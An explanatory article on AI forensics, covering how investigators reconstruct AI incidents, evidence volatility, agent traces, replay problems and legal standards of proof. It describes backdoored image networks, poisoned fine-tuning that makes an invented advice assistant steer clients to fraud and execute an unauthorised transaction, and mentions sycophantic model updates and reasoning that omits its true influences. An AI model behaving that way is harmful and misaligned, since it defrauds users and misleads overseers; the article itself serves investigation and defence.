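# How AI forensics differs from interpretability, auditing, observability and safety monitoring

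## What AI forensics means and where the term came from

AI forensics is the investigation of an artificial intelligence system after an incident. An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm, broke a rule or did something nobody had authorised. The investigator has to work out what the system did, why it did it and who is responsible. The findings also have to withstand challenges from people with an interest in disproving them, such as the company that built the system or the opposing side in a lawsuit.

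AI forensics grew out of digital forensics, the older practice of recovering and testing evidence from computers. It also borrows methods and records from interpretability research, auditing, observability and safety monitoring. It borrows so much that you can't always tell which of these jobs an engineer is doing by watching her read a log.

### One name, several meanings

In much of the research literature, "AI forensics" means using artificial intelligence to help a forensic examiner, for instance by sorting the photographs on a thousand phones seized by police. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) set this usage aside at the start of *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that an AI system leaves over its life, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) call it "AI for forensics" and reserve "AI forensics" for investigations of crimes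 in which an AI system played some part.

Deepfakes, pictures or recordings that an AI system has made or altered to look real, have been placed in both categories. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) lists detecting deepfake video among the jobs in which AI helps the examiner, along with finding doctored regions in photographs and estimating a person's age from a face. Staeves and colleagues instead treat it as one of the questions that can come up when somebody has misused an AI system. Frank Breitinger co-wrote both papers, so the boundary is evidently unsettled. A deepfake test can show that an AI system produced a video, but the examiner must still find out which system and on whose instructions.

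AI Forensics is also the name of a Paris-based European non-profit. In *Looking behind the code*, the group says it investigates "influential and opaque algorithms" on large technology platforms. It has built its own tools for this since 2016, at first under the name Tracking Exposed. The platforms seldom hand over data, so staff imitate users, scrape pages and ask real users to donate their records. In *We can have retaliation against us*, the director, Marc Faddoul, told Ströbele Romero that the group does much of its work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and a growing amount on chatbots. The group passes evidence to the regulators who enforce the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Faddoul complained that the group's name was left unredacted when the US Department of Justice leaked the European case file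 against X. The group's work resembles forensics in that it produces evidence a regulator can use against a hostile company. But the group calls its studies audits, and the term fits because it mostly looks for patterns in how a platform treats many users rather than trying to reconstruct one event.

### What digital forensics supplies

In *Computer Forensics*, a textbook for system administrators and corporate security staff, Kruse and Heiser (2002) summarised the work in three steps. The examiner acquires the evidence without altering or damaging the original, authenticates it by showing that the copy matches the original, and analyses it without modifying it.

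When a firm suspects an employee of passing client files to a competitor, an examiner first copies the disk of the employee's laptop and then works on the copy, because merely switching on the laptop and opening folders could change some of the dates stored on it. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual way to check the copy, which is to compute a message digest of the original and another of the copy and compare the two. A digest is a short string calculated from the data, and even a tiny change in the data yields a different string, so matching digests mean that the copy is faithful.

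Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. To avoid allegations of mishandling or tampering, Kent and colleagues recommend logging everyone who had physical custody of the evidence, what they did and when, and storing it securely whenever nobody is using it. If the laptop spent a weekend in an unlocked office, the employee's lawyer could ask who else had access to it, even if the employee did copy the files. Nobody can fill that gap in the record afterwards, so investigators have to decide before they start collecting evidence whether it may be used in legal or disciplinary proceedings. When they are unsure, Kent and colleagues advise preserving it.

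A clean custody record shows that nobody altered the data after the examiner took it, but not whether the log was accurate when the computer wrote it. AI systems can also be harder to preserve than other evidence. An examiner can keep a disk in a safe for years, but a company that hosts a model may update or retire it between the incident and the investigation, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, leaving the examiner without the version involved in the incident.

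### The founding paper of 2019

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) of the University of New Haven applied these habits to AI. They argued that AI safety research had concentrated on preventing bad behaviour, while AI was spreading into critical technologies much faster than that research could follow. When failures came, police and insurers would want explanations they could rely on. Existing methods for analysing failures were meant to help developers find and fix faults in design and training, and an explanation that is good enough for that purpose may not satisfy a judge. Other experts had noticed the opportunity for a new field the year before, but Baggili and Behzadan wrote that nobody had properly defined it.

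They defined AI forensics as the tools, techniques and protocols, scientific as well as legal, with which one extracts, collects, analyses and reports digital evidence about "failures in AI-enabled systems". An investigation should be able to answer five questions:

- What sequence of events and conditions led to the failure?
- Did malicious actions cause it?
- Which party or parties bear responsibility?
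- Could anyone have prevented it?
- Where did the failure take place?

Investigators can establish the order of events from good logs. To decide whether anyone could have prevented the failure, they must judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A court or a contract ultimately assigns responsibility, however good the technical work is. Baggili and Behzadan had courts in mind throughout and wanted the field to meet the test that US federal judges apply to expert evidence.

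They divided the field into four branches, according to where the evidence is found. In training forensics, the examiner studies the objective the designers set, the settings of the learning process, the examples in the dataset and the history of changes to them. If a delivery robot ran into a pram, for instance, the examiner might find that the examples contained no prams. For a system that learns by trial and error, the examiner studies the environment in which it practised instead of a dataset. Substrate forensics covers the hardware and software platform the system runs on. Most of it is ordinary digital forensics, but it also includes unusual faults, such as memory errors from cosmic rays or a damaged mechanical part that gives a model that works properly false information about its own movements.

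Application forensics concerns the product around the model, including its usage, authentication and file-system logs, which may show that somebody sent the robot strange commands. Model forensics, which the paper covers in the most detail, concerns the trained model. An examiner may need to verify that the model is the one the manufacturer shipped, or to build a replica when the original can't be inspected. The paper uses "ballistics", a term from the identification of guns, for tracing who made a suspicious model and with what tools. The remaining tasks are to record the model's internal values and to look for hidden malicious behaviour.

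Focusing so much on the model now looks less practical. Staeves and colleagues sorted investigative questions by whether existing techniques can answer them, and found little difficulty with those about design documents, access logs and deployment records. Questions about a model's purpose, or why it took a given action, need techniques that do not exist yet. They advise examining the model only as a last resort. They tested their catalogue on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car struck a pedestrian. Most of the 30 AI-related items they found in the public docket were company policies, procedures and other paperwork. Yet when they mapped the four branches of 2019 onto their seven stages of an AI system's life, none fell in the stage that covers such paperwork.

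The word "failure" in the definition has also drawn objections. Schneider and Breitinger were interested in systems that are "malicious by design". If someone alters a drone to drop a parcel on a person, and it does so, it has worked as they intended rather than failed. Schneider and Breitinger instead asked whether the AI system caused the incident and why, and tested some methods on a fictitious case involving image-recognition networks. The overall error rate was 44 percent whether or not they had tampered with a network. One form of tampering showed up in the error rate for the one category of images that mattered in the case, which was 99 percent, compared with 40 percent for the untouched networks. A subtler form left that rate at 42 percent, so the examiner had to search for images that triggered the action when they should not have.

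Staeves and colleagues add cases in which a criminal used an AI system as a tool. A chatbot's stored conversations can be evidence even if the chatbot did not malfunction. A definition that starts from an incident and does not require a malfunction covers most of these cases.

### A boundary in three terms

By 2026 the founding taxonomy had another gap, because it predates the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still call it a useful map, but it contains little on the document stores that such models draw on, or on the records of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They limit AI forensics to work that is post-incident, evidentiary and access-constrained. Throughout their paper they use an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. Over several weeks the assistant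 starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

*Post-incident* means the work starts from something that has already happened. The investigator studies those particular weeks and considers the assistant's general behavior only where it helps explain them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term to distinguish forensics from continuous monitoring and from checks before a system goes into service.

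A finding is *evidentiary* if it can withstand an outside challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. The firm's engineers might satisfy themselves that a corrupted document had misled the assistant, then delete the document. That would be good enough for debugging, but it would destroy the firm's main evidence if it later wanted the provider to share the losses. For that, the firm would need records it can show are unaltered, steps that others can repeat and a documented chain of custody.

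The third term, *access-constrained*, reflects the fact that an investigator rarely has access to the whole system. The firm holds the logs and the instructions it gave the assistant, but not the model. The provider has the model and its training data. A regulator may see only what the assistant told clients, plus whatever the firm and the provider agree to supply. All three can investigate the same incident with equal care and reach conclusions of quite different strength. The paper organises its whole method around these levels of access. The term is doubtful as part of a definition, though, because a police force that obtained everything by warrant would still be doing forensics. Limited access seems to be the usual condition of the work more than a defining feature of it.

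### The four neighbouring practices

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also contrast forensics with related fields, in a sentence or two each. Their paper is a position paper, and the contrasts are claims that still need to be tested against cases. The example of an online shop whose AI assistant answers complaints and grants refunds can show what these related fields are.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, especially by studying the computations inside it. A researcher might look for the internal signals that push the shop's assistant toward granting a refund, and test whether an angry tone strengthens them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that forensics needs such techniques, but say that researchers usually design them to explain behaviour in general settings, without considering how to preserve evidence or reconstruct one past event.

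An auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and judges whether it meets them. For the shop, the criteria might be its refund policy and consumer law, and the auditor might give the assistant several hundred sample complaints to see whether similar cases get similar answers. According to the 2026 account, auditing is as rigorous as forensics but looks forward and takes place before deployment. However, Staeves and colleagues found an internal and an external audit from after the crash in the Uber docket, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

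Observability is the engineering practice of recording enough about a running system to infer its internal state. The shop's engineers collect telemetry: logs of events, metrics such as response times, and traces that follow a single complaint through every step. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard this telemetry as much of the raw material for an investigation. But they say engineers treat it as operating data, not as evidence that needs a documented chain of custody and may be challenged.

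Safety monitoring means checking a system's behaviour as it runs, or soon after, to flag or stop harmful actions. In the shop, a second program might hold every refund above 200 euros until a person has looked at it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't separately contrast forensics with safety monitoring. They mention continuous monitoring only as part of observability, and the fourth field they compare with forensics is AI safety together with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to learn how it can fail. In their view, such work stops short of reconstructing an event and proving the result. Their paper implies that monitoring differs from forensics mainly in timing, because monitoring happens during an event and an investigation happens afterwards. But timing alone doesn't separate the two, since monitoring can also include reviewing the previous day's refunds.

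## How an investigation of an AI system proceeds

After an incident, an investigator first has to establish how much of the system she can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun examine what she can do at each of three levels of access in four phases of a digital investigation: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting.

White-box access means holding the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training data and the records of how the developer trained it. Grey-box access covers the deployment records: the logs, the prompts, the documents the model draws on and the traces of what an agent did with its tools. A company that uses someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common kind. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs and outputs and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get anything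 more. In practice, an investigator may have only part of what a category covers, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

In an invented case, a financial advice assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of documents, the clients' histories and a tool for executing transactions, which is guarded by policy checks. The firm investigates with grey-box access, the model's provider with white-box access and a regulator with black-box access.

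### Collecting evidence before it disappears

The firm can collect its logs, prompts, client histories, document store, tool records and policy check results. The provider can add the weights, the training settings and the data it used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular job. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. There is not yet a standard procedure for getting more from a provider.

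Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Digital investigators already work from an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how soon it disappears. The usual ranking starts with the processor and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, from the most fleeting layer to the most durable:

1. Accelerator memory, the working memory of the chips that run the model. The system may overwrite it within a single request, and investigators can rarely recover it unless someone set up recording in advance.
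2. The assembled context window, which is the full text that the model received for one request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. It usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logged it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. Investigators have these only if a capture was already running.
4. The server's ordinary memory, which holds the state of the serving program and the agent software. Examiners can copy it by conventional means, but their tools are still poor at making sense of AI software.
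5. Serving logs. They are usually easy to recover, provided that somebody had switched logging on.
6. The document store. Its contents change whenever somebody adds, removes or re-indexes a document.
7. The agent's stored traces and memory, if the software kept them.
8. The model's weights and checkpoints, the latter being copies saved during training. They are stable, but only those who hold them can examine them.
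9. The training data and its history. This layer is the most stable and often says the most about poisoning or about where a model came from, but it usually stays with the original developer.

Investigators should first collect the most volatile evidence within reach, even if more durable evidence would prove more. The firm should copy the document store, which employees are still editing, before it negotiates for the model's weights.

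The ranking exposes a problem that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the volatility-reachability inversion. The party harmed first by an incident often can't reach the evidence that best explains it. Evidence near the top of the list is gone unless somebody prepared for the incident, and evidence near the bottom survives but is held by the provider, so the firm has mainly the middle layers. If the cause lies in the provider's fine-tuning data, nothing the firm holds contains it, even though the firm's clients lost the money.

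The ranking is also different for investigators outside the provider. For a regulator testing a web service, the model is one of the more volatile pieces of evidence, because the provider may replace it overnight.

The inversion mostly applies to models that a provider hosts. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on the user's own computer. On Windows and Linux machines, Murtuza recovered plain-text prompt histories and detailed records of which models the user had run. The study assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or shredded files. An examiner who seizes such a machine may get the model's weights as well as the conversations, but still not the training data.

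### What an agent leaves on a disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tried to determine how much survives in the middle layers of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines and connect to a language model so it can send email, run commands and manage files for them.

Gruber and Hilgert read the program's source code to learn where it might store data. They ran it in a virtual machine, copied the disk, carried out one action, copied the disk again and compared the two copies. Once they filtered out background activity, any files that had appeared, disappeared or changed were traces of that action. They checked the contents against what they had typed in.

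The session transcripts were the richest source. They contain the user's messages, each tool call with its result, and any reasoning text the model's provider returned. If the user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file. But each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an examiner who launched it on a seized machine to look around could destroy evidence. The logs' shorter life fits the proposed ranking, which puts logs before stored agent traces.

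Other evidence was never saved to disk. OpenClaw doesn't store the context window, so the examiner must reconstruct it from memory files, configuration backups and the edits recorded in the transcripts. The transcripts don't include changes the user made to those files by hand. The providers of leading commercial models also tend to return summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they caution that reasoning models often leave out what shaped an answer.

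The labels in a transcript can mislead too. When the agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records the instruction as coming from a "user", although no person wrote it. An examiner who missed this could blame the owner for something the agent had decided. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four groups: the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

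They also sort the traces into five categories, covering the agent's reasoning, configuration, memory, communications and actions, and compare them with the findings of an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. That study had recovered nothing on reasoning or actions, partly because the researchers hadn't considered such records as evidence, and partly because newer versions of AutoGen had dropped runtime logging. The OpenClaw study covers only one operating system and one fast-changing program, and it leaves out memory and network traffic, which fill most of the top places in the volatility ranking.

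### Why a replay can fail

Evidence that doesn't change is straightforward to preserve. The provider can compute and sign digests of its weights and fine-tuning data, much as an examiner does with a copied disk. The firm's document store and configuration keep changing, so the firm has to take a snapshot, which shows them as they were when it was taken, perhaps weeks after the steering began. The regulator can keep transcripts, timestamps and the version name that the service reports. In the invented case, she later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

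The update matters because replay is an obvious way to test an explanation. The investigator runs the system again under the recorded conditions and checks whether the behaviour recurs. If the model, the stored documents, the sampling settings or the outside services that an agent consults have changed, she is testing a different system. Gruber and Hilgert kept everything they could constant and still didn't get identical runs. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied.

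Part of the variation arises because computers round decimal numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order in which a chip adds them depends partly on how busy the server is. When two candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model was set always to choose the most likely token. The researchers also showed that special routines on fixed hardware remove much of this variation, so a provider that kept the same machines could replay an incident far more faithfully than an outsider could.

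A single clean replay therefore proves little. If the assistant pushes the fraudulent product in one conversation out of twenty, a set of twenty replays will miss the behavior entirely more than a third of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the need for an exact repeat by feeding the recorded output back through a trusted copy of the model and checking whether the copy would have produced the same tokens. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, and a random seed fixes a noise value *gᵢ* for it. The system emits the token with the highest value of *ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ*, where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A checker who knows the seed can compute the same values with the copy and measure how far the recorded token's value falls below the highest. The gap is zero if the tokens match and usually small if rounding changed the outcome of a near tie. Large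 gaps over many tokens suggest a different model or different settings.

In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. But the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, so the firm and the regulator can't check a closed model without the provider's help.

### What model version attestation would fix

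Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the field lacks a basic tool, which they call model version attestation. This is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. If each of the assistant's answers had carried such a record, the regulator could have checked whether she was testing the model that had advised the clients. The provider would also have to keep old versions, because attestation can't restore a deleted model. It also wouldn't explain why the model behaved as it did.

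The names that providers give their models do not reliably identify the configuration that produced an answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined the most detailed version information then available, a code that OpenAI returns with its answers to identify the configuration. They collected 69,600 observations under six model names over two months. None of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, even those that included a date and were supposed to stay fixed. They also note that in April 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable and reversed the change within four days, all under the same name. Researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

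Engineers have built or proposed some of the parts that attestation would need. *AEX* (2026) describes a signed record that ties a request to its response, which would help if someone disputed a transcript. Other schemes produce a mathematical proof that the right model did the computation, but they are far too slow for daily use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days.

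Most of these schemes need the provider to take part, which is the main obstacle for an outsider. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one defence that a customer can run alone, a statistical test on samples of the service's output. If the developer has published the weights, the test can show whether the service's output matches what those weights produce. With a closed model, the customer can only compare the output with samples she collected earlier. A regulator who happened to sample the assistant before the incident might show that it had changed since, but not which version had advised the clients.

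### Separating the possible causes

In the analysis phase the investigator has to choose between explanations that can look alike from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list these:

- poisoned training data, where somebody planted harmful examples in what the model learned from
- a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off
- prompt injection, where text that the model reads in the course of its work contains instructions and the model follows them
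- a corrupted document store, which feeds the model false information
- a jailbreak, where a user talks the model out of its restrictions
- drift, a change in behaviour over time that nobody planned
- a substituted model, or some other compromise in the supply chain
- an ordinary failure, where a model that is working as built produces something harmful without any attacker.

The categories overlap, since poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor. The two at the bottom are easy to neglect, but both happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their outputs, cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's family of openly released models. The outputs of 11 did not match the published weights. An investigator who assumes an attacker can also waste a lot of time on an ordinary failure. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic, where a bug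 stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

In the invented case, each party's access limits what it can find. The provider links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples by using training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high confidence.

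The firm compares its prompts, documents, tool records and policy logs. It finds a suspicious document but can't reproduce the steering with that document alone, and it finds that the policy checks ran as configured. Its conclusion gets medium confidence. The document could still have made things worse in combination with the poisoned examples. And if the checks ran as configured while an unauthorised transaction went through, someone should review whether the configuration was adequate.

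The regulator builds a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the assistant's observed behaviour. She can use it to show that the harmful advice was systematic, but she can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the text it was given, so confidence in her finding is low. Baggili and Behzadan pointed out in 2019 that such surrogates are approximate and that examiners would need a way to quantify the uncertainty before relying on them in legal proceedings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list quantifying this uncertainty as an open problem.

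The firm's question about its policy checks suggests that looking for a single cause may be a mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends that investigators trace a chain of causes well beyond the immediate technical failure. Its model is aviation, where investigators trace causes back through maintenance schedules and training. The provider's finding explains why the assistant favoured the product, but not why nobody noticed for several weeks.

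Investigators who use AI to read long records also risk stopping too early. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), language models tend to settle on a plausible failure before exploring the rest of the evidence. The paper proposes testing several explanations and rejecting each one only when evidence contradicts it. A careful human investigator would do the same with the list above.

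### Whether someone built the system to cause the incident

Schneider and Breitinger start from a suspicion that the system did what somebody had trained it to do. The examiner can test this by checking whether the suspect system reacts more strongly than comparable systems to things connected with the incident. They assume that the examiner can feed images to an image-recognition network and read its activations (the values of its artificial neurons) from memory, but has no source code. They call this grey-box access, though it would be closer to white-box in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme.

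One fictitious case involves a drone that films football matches and is supposed to follow the referee. In the tampered version, the drone also recognises one player by her shirt number and drops on her. The examiner has similar, unlabelled footage. She erases one person at a time from an image to find out which activations belong to that person. Software then sorts the activations into 500 groups. For a representative of each group, it retrieves the six images that produce the strongest response. The examiner checks whether the images in each set have something suspicious in common, such as the number 10.

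The method worked well when the untouched drone did not need to read shirt numbers. Schneider and Breitinger scored how consistently the top images showed the suspect number, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores over the groups. In the networks' top layers, the average was 5.0 for tampered networks and zero for untouched ones. When the untouched drone also had to tell players apart by their numbers, the averages were 1.3 for tampered networks and 0.4 for untouched ones. The difference was still statistically significant, but finding a detector for the number 10 no longer showed that somebody had planted it. The examiner would need a clean network for comparison and might have to train one.

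The example of a parcel drone shows what investigators gain from access to a system's internals. When the attacker replaced the images of proper landing areas, the tampering showed up in the error rate. In a subtler version of the attack, he kept those images and added his own.

For that subtler version, the examiner shows the network sets of unlabelled images and ranks how readily each set triggers the drop. Among 97 possible responses, the drop had a median rank of 2 for images like the legitimate targets, 4 for images like the attacker's and 12 for unrelated images, with wide variation between networks. Outputs could therefore rule out many unrelated images, but they did not clearly separate images like the attacker's from those like the legitimate targets. To separate these, Schneider and Breitinger counted the internal features that each set shared with a comparison set, which averaged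 2.14 for images like the attacker's and 0.10 for images like the legitimate targets.

Another experiment suggests that the internal methods are fragile. Schneider and Breitinger tried to tell from activations whether the examiner's images covered every category that a network had learned. If the images left out a category, the examiner might miss what had triggered the incident. Lowering a cut-off from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the method's accuracy from 92 to 13 percent with one network and set of images, and raised it from 33 to 87 percent with another network and set. Schneider and Breitinger describe ways to choose the cut-off from plots, but in a real case the examiner would have no known answers to check her choice against.

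### Does confidence fall as access narrows?

Finally, the investigator has to report her findings in a form that non-specialists can follow, without overstating them, and in time for any legal deadline. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect a white-box investigation to produce a causal account, a grey-box one a partial reconstruction with probabilities, and a black-box one only a description of behaviour. They also expect black-box findings to be the hardest to get admitted in court.

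In the invented case, the firm files a report that combines the provider's findings with its own. It assigns high confidence to the poisoned fine-tuning, medium confidence to the path through its own deployment, and low confidence to the externally observed behaviour because the model has since changed.

That last grade is hard to accept. If the regulator has dated transcripts in which the assistant recommends the product to hundreds of clients, she can be quite sure that it did so, even if the provider later changed the model. She can't establish why it did so, or whether the updated model would do the same. How confident she can be depends on the claim as well as on her access.

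The high grade is doubtful too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe white-box techniques as often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and difficult for others to reproduce. They want investigators to treat the results as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause. A link between the steering and some training examples is a good lead, which the provider could test by retraining the model without those examples and checking whether the steering stopped. The case doesn't mention such a test.

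The provider also has an interest in the outcome, so the investigator with the best access may be the one outsiders have most reason to question. In this example, the provider traces the fault to its own fine-tuning data. If it had instead blamed the suspicious document in the firm's store, the firm could have replayed the document against the parts of the system it controlled but could not have checked the provider's analysis of the model.

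The provider may also lack evidence that the firm has. It can examine the weights, but the firm keeps the policy logs and the clients' histories, and without them nobody can show how the transaction went through. Greater access makes more tests possible, as with the parcel drone, but a white-box finding doesn't always deserve more confidence than a black-box one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across real investigations. Their own case cannot test it, because they decided in advance what each party would find. A fairer test would be to plant a known fault in a working system and give the same incident to several teams with different access to the system. Schneider and Breitinger took the first step by tampering with their own networks, but these were only small image classifiers.

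## What an investigation is for and how much proof it needs

How sure an investigator must be depends on how the finding will be used. A company can remove a component on a hunch, but a court must be nearly certain before it sends someone to prison. People investigate incidents mainly to fix the system, report to a regulator, learn how to prevent similar incidents elsewhere, or decide who is liable or guilty.

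All four came up after the Uber crash of 2018, which killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days later the state's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, largely because of a video of the crash. Within two weeks Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so no court had to rule on their claim. The company also changed its practices. When it returned to public roads that December, it put two employees in each car and left the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on.

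The National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to publish its findings. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The board also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A county prosecutor had already decided there was no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash.

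These outcomes are compatible. The board could criticise Uber's procedures without proving that the company had committed a crime, and the governor didn't need to know the cause to stop the tests.

The purposes can still conflict. BRG's *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026) recommends that every investigation end in a concrete repair plan that distinguishes failures of policy, controls and oversight, because each needs a different remedy. BRG, a consultancy that offers such investigations, also advises companies to involve lawyers before they define the scope, collect data or write anything down. An inquiry directed by a lawyer may be privileged, meaning an opponent can't demand to see it. That protects a company that expects to be sued. But other companies can't learn from a secret report, and lawyers may control whether the engineers who have to fix the fault can read it.

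### How much proof each purpose requires

The thresholds differ because they depend on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose *p* is the probability that a suspicion is true, *A* the loss from acting on it when it is false, and *B* the loss from failing to act when it is true. Acting is better when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose an online shop suspects that a document is making its AI assistant grant improper refunds. If removing a harmless document would cost 200 euros and leaving a harmful one in place would cost 19,800, the shop should remove it once the probability that it is harmful passes 1 percent, rather than wait for proof. It should keep a copy in case someone needs better proof later.

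In an ordinary civil case, a mistake in favour of one side is usually about as bad as a mistake in favour of the other. *A* and *B* are then equal and the threshold is 50 percent, so the claimant wins if her version is more likely than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities.

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent. US courts also use a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones, called clear and convincing evidence, which many states apply to claims of fraud. Courts generally refuse to put numbers on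 these standards, but when C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed US federal judges for a 1982 law review article, their answers averaged about 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and about 90 percent for reasonable doubt.

Reporting to a regulator usually takes less proof than winning a lawsuit, because the regulator can investigate further. Investigations meant to improve safety have no single standard of proof. An accident board gives the probable cause of a crash, but it can also recommend removing a hazard that may not have contributed. Similarly, if investigators find that an AI assistant can execute transactions while its policy checks are offline, they can recommend a change even if the checks were running during the incident.

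### What a US court asks of an expert

Before a jury in a US federal court can weigh an expert's technical finding, the judge must decide whether to admit the testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule dates from 1975, and in 1993 the Supreme Court told judges how to apply it to scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Baggili and Behzadan, who wanted AI forensics to meet this test, wrote that the "Daubert process" resulted from Rule 702, but they mistakenly said courts had adopted the rule in 1993.

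The court made trial judges gatekeepers and suggested four factors, which National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) summarises along these lines:

- whether the expert's theory or technique rests on a hypothesis that somebody can test
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- whether it has a known or potential rate of error
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

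A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor, and the judge can consider other matters. The judge is supposed to examine the expert's method and reasoning, not whether the conclusion seems right. Before 1993, the main test in many courts was general acceptance. AI forensics would have struggled under that test because it is a new field with few methods that a whole community accepts.

In *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a judge's duty to screen expert testimony covers technical experts as well as scientists, so an investigator who reads logs could not avoid scrutiny by calling herself an engineer. The disputed expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch, found too few signs that the driver had misused it, and concluded that the tyre must have been defective. The manufacturer objected to his method, the trial judge excluded his testimony, and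 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. AI investigators often reason in a similar way. Someone who concludes that the training data must have been poisoned, because she found nothing wrong with the prompts, needs to show that her search would have found a bad prompt if there had been one.

Rule 702, reproduced in Trial Magazine (2025), sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, it must come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show the court that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. According to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, the change was meant to correct widespread misapplication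 of the rule. Many courts had left doubts about an expert's method to the jury, when the judge should have settled them first. One reason for the confusion was that *Daubert* mentions the standard of proof only in a footnote.

A single piece of evidence may face several standards. Suppose prosecutors accuse an employee of planting a document that made a financial firm's AI assistant steal from clients. They can get the assistant's transcript admitted with just enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is genuine. To get their expert's analysis of the transcript admitted, they must convince the judge that her method is more likely than not reliable, but the judge doesn't have to decide whether the analysis is correct. To convict the employee, they must persuade the jury of his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

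Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect courts to be most reluctant to admit findings from investigators with the least access to a system. The *Daubert* factors only partly support this. An investigator with a model's weights can use techniques that an outsider can't, but Schneider and Breitinger found that a small change in a cut-off could ruin one such technique. An expert would also have trouble stating an error rate for it. An outsider who sends a service the same question a thousand times and counts the answers has a simple method that the other side can repeat. The resulting claim is narrower, but a judge may find it easier to accept.

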